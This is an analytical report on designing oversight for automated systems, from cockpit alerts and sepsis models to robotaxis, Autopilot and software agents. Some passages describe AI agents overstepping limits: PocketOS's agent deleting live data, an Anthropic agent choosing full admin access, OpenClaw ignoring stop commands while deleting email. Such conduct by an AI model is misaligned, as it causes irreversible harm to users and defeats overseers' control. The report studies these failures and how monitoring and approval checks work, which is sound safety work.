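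The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. A committee also advised manufacturers to share their safety assumptions with airlines and use airlines' feedback to check them. In response, the FAA (2022) said it would evaluate its rules and standards. In a GAMA (2023) report, an industry working group listed response times and the choice of representative test pilots among the topics that needed work.

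Progress on cockpit alerts has been slow. In March 2024, advisers to the FAA (2024) learned that a planned research project on design standards for these alerts no longer had confirmed funding. That October, a report to the FAA (2024) repeated the request to give the project high priority.

### Epic's sepsis model: other hospitals' patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for American hospitals, sells a model that uses patients' records to warn staff of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had published a large independent test of it.

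Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, using about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. In 1,000 stays, staff would get about 180 alerts, about 23 of them correct, and 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

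Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The requirement is reasonable, but it leaves part of the validation to each hospital, and many don't have the staff to do it.

In 2022, Epic changed how the model defines the start of sepsis, made it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model that learns from such orders can look accurate by flagging infections that doctors already suspect. A later study at the same hospital, based on records from before these changes, found that the model did little better than chance when researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood test for infection.

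The 2021 results therefore don't describe the current version, and good results at a hospital that trained the model on local data are weak evidence that it will work at one that hasn't. Each hospital can test the model fairly cheaply by running it for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients.

### The US Navy's drone boats

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water, according to David Jeans of Reuters. The boats came from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The captain of a support boat had been thrown into the water during another test weeks earlier. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents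 During Testing* (2025) adds that the support boat capsized.

TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) mentions communication failures and human error as well as software faults. The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the causes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. According to Dawn (2025), the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, and described its own testing as a "competitive and iterative approach".

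Both accidents happened during tests, which exist to find faults, so neither was a deployment failure. The collision between two empty boats exposed a fault with fairly little harm. The accident with the support boat is more worrying because a person was on board. Testers could reasonably have kept people further away until they knew how the drones behaved, or stopped every drone as soon as one failed. It matters more whether the Navy repairs the faults and repeats the tests before sailors have to depend on the boats.

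### Testing and speed at the Pentagon

In 1983, the US Congress created an office to oversee how the armed forces test weapons in realistic conditions. The office is independent of the people who develop the weapons and reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memorandum ordering the cuts, argues that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

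Sources differ on how large the office had been. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives figures that add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the total staff before the cut at 94. An August 2026 protest letter from members of the two Armed Services Committees, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), cites a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian posts.

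The office also reduced the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons, according to the GAO. On the GAO's lower staff figures, each civilian post covered about three programmes before the staff cut and nearly six just after it. If the office still oversees 173 programmes, the posts restored by January brought this down to about four. Staff told the GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months, some also could not access the central collection of test data, which a contractor managed.

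The letter quotes the GAO's warning that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The signatories oppose the reorganisation and chose quotations that support their case, but the warning itself comes from the GAO. They also complain that the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Without such reports, people outside the Pentagon are less likely to learn about a weapon's known faults.

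The testing system had problems before the cuts. In December 2025, the GAO found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely left out early involvement of testers. When testers join only at the end, the faults they find are expensive to fix, and the testers appear to have caused the delay. This partly supports Hegseth's complaint about slow testing, but the remedy would be to involve testers sooner.

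Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, a main criterion for buying AI models is whether the latest ones can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also lists testing among the possible "blockers" to speed and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing are "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) notes.

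Thirty days may be enough for some uses. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious error less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers would need 3,000 trials without a serious error, or 100 a day. A team could do that for a tool that summarises documents, if each summary is quick to check, but could hardly do it for a tool that helps to choose targets, because each realistic trial would need trained staff and a plausible battle scenario. The team would have to repeat the testing for each new model.

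The Deputy Secretary of Defense can already waive most of the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) fears that the update to the directive ordered in June could also shorten testing. But a law listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. A Senate committee has also approved legislation that would write the reviews into law, set testing criteria and create a collection of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The testing office would have a central role, so the legislation's effect would depend on the office's remaining staff.

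### When early deployment is justified

Delaying deployment until a system is proven safe can also cause deaths. Kalra and Paddock warn that a test can fail to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers when they are, and that the resulting delay would needlessly prolong the risks of human driving. Some faults also appear only in use, because no test programme can reproduce every road or every way an operator might type commands.

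At the 2013 death rate, a self-driving system that took over a tenth of American driving would save about 650 lives a year if it were 20% safer than human drivers, and cause about 650 more deaths a year if it were 20% more dangerous. Finding out which would take 11 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 test cars would need 500 years to cover that distance, while the deployed system would cover it in two weeks. If it proved more dangerous, about 25 more people would have died in those two weeks than if humans had been driving.

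A slower release would take longer to cover the same 11 billion miles, so about the same number of people would die before the answer was known. On these figures, it would be reasonable to release a system that was as likely to be safer as more dangerous, because delaying a safer system by a year would lead to far more deaths than using a dangerous one for two weeks.

That argument depends on several things that are true of road deaths but not of much else. People notice and count them, and there is a good record of how often human drivers kill people, so anyone can make the comparison. The argument also depends on officials being able and willing to take the system off the road after two weeks, even though millions of people had come to rely on it. Some of the 25 dead would be pedestrians who had never agreed to take part.

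The Therac-25 does not meet these conditions. Hospitals liked it because it was quicker to set up and could treat more patients a day. Those were real benefits, but the hospitals failed to recognise some of its overdoses. With the 737 MAX, airlines could have kept flying older 737s while Boeing tested the pilots' response properly. The delay would have been expensive but would probably have led to few deaths. Sepsis kills many people, so a good warning system is worth having early, but a hospital could learn most of what it needs to know from a silent trial, without exposing patients to bad advice.

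The case for early use is stronger when mistakes are easy to reverse. If a coding agent can only propose changes, users will discover its weaknesses quickly and with little damage. PocketOS discovered a weakness in its agent when the agent deleted the company's data.

Armies at war may have the best argument for deploying a system early, because soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon that works most of the time. A commander might well accept a drone boat that stalls on one trip in 20 if the alternative is to send a crew. But she needs to know that it stalls so that she can keep other boats clear of it and have another way to finish the job. If she receives the boat before anyone has measured how often it fails, she can't plan for the failures, and her sailors will discover them during missions.

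## Design measures against operator error

Designers can plan for operators' errors, much as a navy that knows how often its drone boats stall can keep other boats clear of them. Designers don't have to wait for an accident to learn what errors operators will make.

One method for finding causes of operator error in advance is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who studied the Therac-25 accidents. As she and John Thomas explain in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback they get. The analyst then works out how each command could lead to a hazard and why someone might give it in that way. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, puts human operators and automated controllers in the same diagram, so the analyst asks the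 same questions about both. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and notes that engineers can use it early in design or on systems already in service.

The analyst asks whether harm could follow if someone does not give a command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The answers depend on context. For example, braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off.

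### Four ways "proceed" can go wrong

Suppose a driverless car has stopped because its software cannot determine what to do, and a remote assistant can tell it to proceed. The car could endanger people by moving into someone's path or by staying where it blocks the road.

When a self-driving car asks a person for confirmation and gets no answer, it stays where it is. This happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation. The requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer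 cars.

Even a modest overload causes long delays. If 50 assistants can each answer two questions a minute, together they can answer 100 a minute. If cars send 120 a minute, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait six minutes. Cars must therefore be designed so that one with no answer after a set time either crosses cautiously on its own or gets out of the traffic.

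Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and has since begun giving them more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. But pulling over requires a free space, and a commentary from Stanford Law School's CIS notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately.

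An assistant's answer can also send a car forward when it should stay stopped, as the wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin did. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin car nevertheless followed the wrong answer. It had requested help because it could not determine whether the school bus was active, so it was poorly placed to judge the answer. It would be more dependable to require the car to stay stopped until two assistants, neither of whom can see the other's answer, agree that it may go. This would double the staff time needed for each such question, which would make a backlog like San Francisco's worse.

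A remote assistant's instruction to proceed can be out of date by the time the car moves. The companies that gave Markey's office average one-way delays reported 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, but 14 metres if the assistant takes ten seconds to look at the pictures and answer. For a stationary car, the assistant's thinking time therefore matters much more than the network delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where the software still drives. Each answer must carry the time of the picture it refers to, and the car must discard the answer if it is too old or something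 new has entered the car's path.

The question of how long a command lasts applies only to continuous commands, such as holding the brakes on. "Proceed" takes an instant to send, but the car acts on it for several seconds, so the analyst should treat it as a permission with a beginning and an end. For example, a remote assistant might let the car cross the centre line to pass a parked lorry, and the car might use the same permission to pass a cyclist further on. The car might also stop on the wrong side of the road if the connection drops while it is there. Each permission should therefore cover one manoeuvre and end at a stated place, and a car that loses permission halfway should go to the nearest safe stopping place.

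Leveson and Thomas call their four categories "provably complete", but an analyst who asks all four questions still has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe. She could easily have examined "proceed" at a single broken traffic light without imagining a whole district of them. STPA is also a worst-case method and gives no probabilities. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists. This keeps them from assuming the safeguard will work, but it produces a long list with little indication of where to spend money. To rank the items, a designer needs to know how often each command occurs. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene.

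### Catching wrong entries

A range check compares an entry with a limit before the machine acts on it. The check is easy to run, but choosing the limit is difficult. A hard limit has to allow the largest entry anyone could legitimately need, so smaller errors get through. If a hospital usually gives 10 mg of a drug but sometimes gives 100 mg, a limit of 100 mg will not stop a nurse who types an extra zero. Separate limits for each ward, or for each patient's weight, would catch more errors, but someone has to set them and keep them up to date. People get past soft limits by dismissing the warning, as the Citigroup trader did, and get past hard limits by splitting a large order into small ones.

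Unlike a warning, an interlock blocks an unsafe action even if nobody is paying attention. It will also sometimes stop safe work, for example when a switch jams, and staff who lose enough time this way may tape the switch down. An official override that expires automatically and leaves a record gives them less reason to do so. Someone should also find out why an interlock keeps stopping the machine, since the interlocks on the Therac-20 concealed a software fault that killed patients in the next model.

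Operators can avoid mode errors if the modes look or feel different. The zeros added to the A320's display help because "-3300" does not look like an angle, even to a pilot who is sure of the mode. Separate knobs would let pilots feel the difference without looking, but they take up panel space and require retraining. Removing one of the modes would prevent the error altogether, but it would also remove a function that some pilots presumably want. A mode display fails when people get used to it and stop reading it.

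### Limiting what an agent can damage

An office worker's instruction to a software agent has no obvious range of valid values to check it against, so the most useful measures limit what the agent can access or how much of any damage it causes is permanent.

| Measure | How it works | What it costs | How people defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent's access covers only its task | Someone has to set permissions for each kind of task | A developer in a hurry gives the agent her own access |
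| Separate test and live environments | The agent works on a copy | The company has to run the copy and keep it realistic | Someone puts a live password in the copy to get a test working |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays recoverable for a set time | Storage, and slower erasure of data that customers want gone | Someone shortens the delay or purges the data by hand |
| Independent backups | The agent's credentials do not reach the copies | Storage and regular practice at restoring data | Staff keep the backup password with the others |

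A company needs several of these measures, because an agent can get past one of them, as PocketOS's did when it crossed from the test environment to live data with a single token. Each measure also has gaps even when nobody makes a mistake. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most office staff would notice that anything was missing. A company that backs up its data once a day will lose 12 hours of work on average, even if the restoration goes perfectly.

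The agent itself may also choose broader access than the task needs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked its coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked it, but a limit that the agent could rewrite would not have helped.

The strictest form of narrow access is a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can work without being able to reach anything outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Users can avoid that work by switching off the safeguards. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking.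 In the company's breakdown, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python, which gives it nearly as much freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Many of these users had few good alternatives. Wang and colleagues observe that people often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and approving every step, and argue that users need controls in between. Approving every step does not guarantee safety, because all 12 kinds of failure that the researchers identified occurred at low autonomy as well as high.

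### Attention monitoring and the Autopilot recall

A car can monitor its driver by sensing force on the steering wheel or by using a camera to watch the driver's face. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a warning, repeats it more insistently and eventually turns off the driver assistance. The system gives some needless alarms and takes away some of the driver's privacy. A driver can also defeat it by attaching a weight to the wheel or covering the camera.

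Tesla's Autopilot recall is the largest test of such measures. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes its review of 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489, because the other vehicle was at fault, for example, or because there was too little information. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
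- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

In at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes, drivers apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much of the driving it did. The figures don't show how many of these crashes would have happened without Autopilot, since inattentive people also crash ordinary cars.

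Tesla filed the recall in December 2023 for about two million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- An optional setting let drivers turn Autopilot on with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also cancel the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably.
- The car demanded more attention when it approached traffic lights and similar controls off the highway.
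- It monitored the driver more closely just after she turned Autopilot on.
- Drivers whose inattention had forced Autopilot off three or five times, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera, lost the feature for a week.
- Attention warnings on two models became larger and moved higher on the screen.

The optional setting prevents a mode error. Without it, a driver who nudges the wheel can cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control stays on. Because the car keeps its speed, she has little indication that she alone is now steering. But the setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that they could change it while driving. Fortune (2024) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, asking what kind of remedy "doesn't actually get turned on". His objection seems right, because drivers who don't know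 about the mode error have no reason to look for a setting that prevents it.

By April 2024, NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars with the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, so every type of crash in the original investigation had recurred. NHTSA also tested updated cars with the camera obscured and found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began. It opened an inquiry into whether the update worked.

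Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the remedy failed, because some would have remained even if it had prevented half of all such crashes. To measure the remedy's effect, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot before and after the update, so it asked Tesla for those distances by month up to the recall filing and by week after that. Tesla had released other updates to reduce skids on wet roads and some collisions in turning lanes, so even a clear fall in crashes would be hard to attribute to the attention checks. NHTSA has apparently not published a conclusion.

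NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied, or 98.8%. This figure counts cars that received the software and does not measure whether their drivers watch the road more.

The same question has come up about Waymo's software fix for school bus violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied it had received no citations since March.

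The week-long suspension gives drivers a motive to pay attention, so it probably works best on drivers who know they shouldn't look at their phones but do. It does less for a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else, because neither a camera nor a wheel sensor can detect that well. Reminders have limits too. The driver killed in Florida had received repeated warnings, and displaying "Verify" did not help the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

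### Training for rare events

Realistic training gives operators practice at noticing and handling failures they may never have faced at work. Simulator sessions cost money and take people away from their jobs. Their value depends on surprising the crew, because crews that face the same engine failure at the start of every exercise learn to handle that exercise rather than unexpected failures.

A company could train the people who approve an agent's actions while they work by occasionally replacing a harmless request with a dangerous-looking one that does nothing, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If real dangers occur once in 10,000 requests and the company inserts a fake one every 200, reviewers will see 50 fakes for each real danger. They will have more reason to stay alert, and the company will learn how many fakes they catch. The exercise fails if reviewers learn to recognize the fakes,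 so someone has to keep inventing new ones. The company should tell reviewers afterwards which requests were fake, or they may conclude that the agent is much worse than it is.

Larwood and colleagues suggest a cheaper measure, monitoring operators for unusual patterns in what they accept. An operator who approves 200 requests in a row, each within a second, is probably not reading them. But if a manager sets a minimum reading time, operators may just wait and then click.

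### Lockouts

A lockout prevents a system from working outside its intended domain. For example, a drone might be unable to take off when the wind exceeds its limit, and a driver-assistance system might work only on mapped motorways. A lockout works even if the operator doesn't know or respect the limits, but the system must be able to detect the conditions reliably.

Tesla's remedy did not include a lockout for ordinary roads. NHTSA's letter lists drivers' ability to use Autopilot off the highway as a problem, and Tesla responded with a stricter attention check near traffic controls. Drivers could therefore still use Autopilot where lorries turn across the road. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reported that the regulator could make Tesla limit where the system works. A lockout in heavy rain might also have prevented some of the 145 crashes on slippery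 roads, since NHTSA found that drivers were using Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. Some of those cars would probably have skidded even with a person steering.

A lockout stops drivers from using the system on safe roads when a map is out of date or a sensor is wrong. Withdrawing help suddenly is also dangerous, because the driver may not be ready to take over. It is safer for the system to refuse to engage at the start of a trip, or to warn the driver and slow down well before the edge of the permitted area. Determined users can get around a lockout by feeding the system a false location or refusing software updates. Others will switch to a product without one, which gives makers a commercial reason not to be the first to add a lockout.

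### Why a second check adds less than it promises

The usual argument for having two people check the same work is that the second will catch most of the errors the first misses. If the first reviewer catches 90% of 1,000 errors, 100 remain. If the second catches 90% of those, 10 remain, or 1% of the original errors.

The calculation requires the second reviewer to be as good at finding the errors that the first one missed as at finding any others. If he trusts his colleague and simply accepts her verdict in a share t of cases, the proportion of errors that remain is

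0.1 × [t + (1 − t) × 0.1]

If t is 50%, 5.5% of the errors remain. If t is 90%, 9.1% remain, so the second reviewer has removed hardly any. The first reviewer may also relax because she knows that someone will check after her. If each reviewer catches only 80% of errors as a result, 4% remain even when they work independently, which is four times what the organisation expected.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without ever having met. Anthropic's experiment gives enough numbers to check this. Each of 1,053 dangerous commands went to a human tester and, separately, to an automated check:

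| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If people and the check had erred independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Some commands were presumably harder for both to detect. Adding a person to the automated check would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

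Anthropic tested ordinary approval prompts, so a trained reviewer who saw only a few commands a day might add much more protection. Organisations can also make reviewers more independent by having the second reviewer record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, or work from different information. A pharmacist who recalculates a dose from the patient's weight is more likely to find an error than one who reads through the doctor's arithmetic.

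### Should checks depend on whether an action can be undone?

Opponents of confirmations and lockouts argue that these measures slow people down and that people then find ways round them. The workarounds in Claude Code support this argument. Each extra request can also make the others less effective, since people in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 prompts. A company that adds a confirmation for every file an agent opens may therefore make its staff less likely to notice a deletion.

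The usual reply is to check an action according to how hard it would be to undo. A simple calculation shows why. A check is worth its cost if

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the probability that the check catches the error, L is the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and a person spends 20 cents' worth of time on each prompt. If she catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, the check is worthwhile only when an error would cause a lasting loss of more than about $1,470. An automated check that caught 89% for the same price would be worthwhile above about $225. Asking a person to approve changes to a draft would waste her time, while asking her to approve the deletion of a customer database clearly would not.

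Asking for approval less often also gives the user more time to consider each request. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day and its user spends ten seconds on each, she spends 33 minutes in total. If only four of the actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in eight minutes.

In outline, Anthropic's automated check tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions herself again. The check is supposed to block some actions every time, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere, so a user who wants to take one of them has to switch to another mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review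 high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. A model also graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product. The check can also disrupt users' work. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses it, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

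It can be difficult to tell which actions are reversible. The deletion at PocketOS seemed repairable from a backup until the founder learned that the backups were on the same volume. An agent can restore a file it has changed, but it cannot take back an email that someone has read. Many small edits, each easy to undo, can also leave a document that nobody knows how to restore. Deployers should therefore test whether they can undo an action before they remove the check on it.

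Reversibility is a poor guide to which actions should require approval when almost none can be undone. Drivers and nurses cannot undo a turn or a dose, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would stop their work. Designers in these settings have to base the requirement on how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. They also have to rely more on interlocks and lockouts, which can act in the fraction of a second before a collision, when no one has time to read a prompt.

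## Counting human causes and assigning responsibility

An organisation with a limited budget could choose better between interlocks, training, narrower permissions and more staff if it knew how much harm operators' errors cause. Several widely quoted figures for operator error count different things, and none of them shows how many accidents would be avoided if operators stopped making mistakes.

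### What the records count

Wang and colleagues collected 695 agent incidents from a June 2026 snapshot of two public databases. They searched by product name, by the databases' "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against news reports and excluded 255 because no real agent was involved, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

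To build the categories, two researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the groups more than 16 times and ended up with 12 kinds of failure. An incident could have several labels, and the 695 incidents received 1,142 in total. To test the categories, two researchers independently labelled 139 incidents. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the kind of failure, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

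The researchers also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 cases, the user took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 cases) | High autonomy (242 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent exceeded what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
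| People saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

Wang and colleagues decline to infer, for example, that autonomy makes failures harder to stop but does not make agents exceed their instructions more often. One reason is that publicly reported cases may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so the columns partly compare newer systems with older ones. Estimating how often agents fail would also require knowing how many tasks they complete without trouble, which the databases do not record.

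The search also missed some incidents, since the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of those in the databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of categories may be more complete than the collection of incidents.

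None of the 12 categories is "operator error". The category for exceeding what the user delegated includes the case of a student who asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional and got back a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes. She had made no mistake, but other cases are harder to judge. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email in bulk. It kept going despite repeated commands from her phone to stop, and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. An analyst might blame her for giving the agent access to her inbox, or the maker for a stop command that did not work. Wang and colleagues label the failed stop without assigning fault.

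Such judgements would be easier if either database recorded how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, and whether anyone could undo the result.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 documents for *The AI Risk Repository*, a database at MIT. They had enough information to code 1,480 of the descriptions by cause, and attributed 42% of these to AI systems and 38% to people. The remaining 21% were unclear or arose from both together (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

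These percentages describe what writers worry about, because the database lists risks named in documents, not events that happened. It does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a catastrophic risk counts the same as a minor one. The share attributed to humans includes both intentional harm and mistakes.

Many of the best remedies for human error are technical. The extra zeros on the A320's display and a hard block on the size of a share basket both work without making anyone more careful. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training and AI-caused risks through technical standards, but it would be a mistake for regulators to take this literally.

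In 2006, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues published a study of 221 mishaps with American military drones over ten years. They used a scheme based on Reason's ideas, which records the operator's actions, working conditions, supervision and organisation. The study found that human factors in the drones' operation played a part in about 60% of the mishaps, and that recurring weaknesses in organisation, supervision or working conditions contributed to more than half. These groups overlap because a single mishap can have causes at several levels. Most drones of that period had a pilot at the controls, so the figures may not apply to drones that fly themselves.

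### The claim about 94% of road crashes

Supporters of self-driving cars have often said that human error causes 94% of road crashes. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) traces the claim to a short statistical summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015).

Between July 2005 and December 2007, NHTSA's investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason". This is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, and is often the last failure in the chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. NHTSA warns in its summary that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault.

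Suppose 100 drivers crash at a junction because they look too late, and in 60 of those crashes a hedge also hid the oncoming traffic. Careful drivers would have prevented all 100 crashes, and cutting the hedge would have prevented 60. These preventable shares add up to 160% because 60 of the crashes could have been prevented either way. In a survey that records only one reason per crash, the shares must add up to 100%. If the recorded reason is always the last failure, the survey will attribute all 100 crashes to the drivers and none to the hedge.

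NHTSA's investigators also did not inspect the vehicles in detail, and mostly recorded faults visible from outside, such as tyre problems. A witness who wrote to the Maine legislature nevertheless cited the 94% and 2% figures when arguing that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer. The survey is poor evidence for that, because investigators would rarely have recorded hidden faults.

The figure is also weak evidence of how many crashes automation would prevent. Of the critical reasons assigned to drivers, 41% were failures to notice something, 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11% were errors in controlling the car. Another 7% were mostly cases of drivers falling asleep. A computer does not fall asleep, but it can fail to recognise a pedestrian or misjudge what she will do next. Automation may remove one kind of error and introduce another, so its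 benefit depends on how automated cars perform, which the survey did not measure.

### Is the last human act the cause?

Recording the last human act is practical because investigators can often identify it quickly and agree on what it was. The operator may also have been the last person who could have prevented the harm, and it would be strange to omit that.

Leveson objects that the chain of events has no natural starting point. An investigator working backwards can always ask what led to each step, but it is easy to stop at a person, because "she wasn't paying attention" sounds like a complete explanation. Leveson argues that the operator's error itself needs to be explained by looking at how people designed and managed the system. At Citigroup, for example, investigators who stopped at the trader's typing would not have found that there was no limit on the size of a basket.

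Medical device engineers have tried to separate error from blame in their vocabulary. In 1995, William Hyman argued in a trade magazine for the term "use error" instead of "user error". The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366, adopted the new term, explaining that such errors result much more often from poor interface design than from carelessness. It defines a use error as an act or omission that makes a device respond differently from what its maker intended or its user expected. An investigator can therefore record that a nurse entered the wrong dose without deciding whether she was to blame.

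The new term does not guarantee a better investigation, since a hospital can write "use error" on a form, retrain the nurse and keep the same confusing pump. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, would drop the idea of error altogether. He argues that people constantly adjust how they work, and that others call an adjustment an error only when it turns out badly. That is a useful warning against hindsight, but investigators would still need some way to describe a trader typing 58 million into the wrong field, which was unintended even before any shares were sold.

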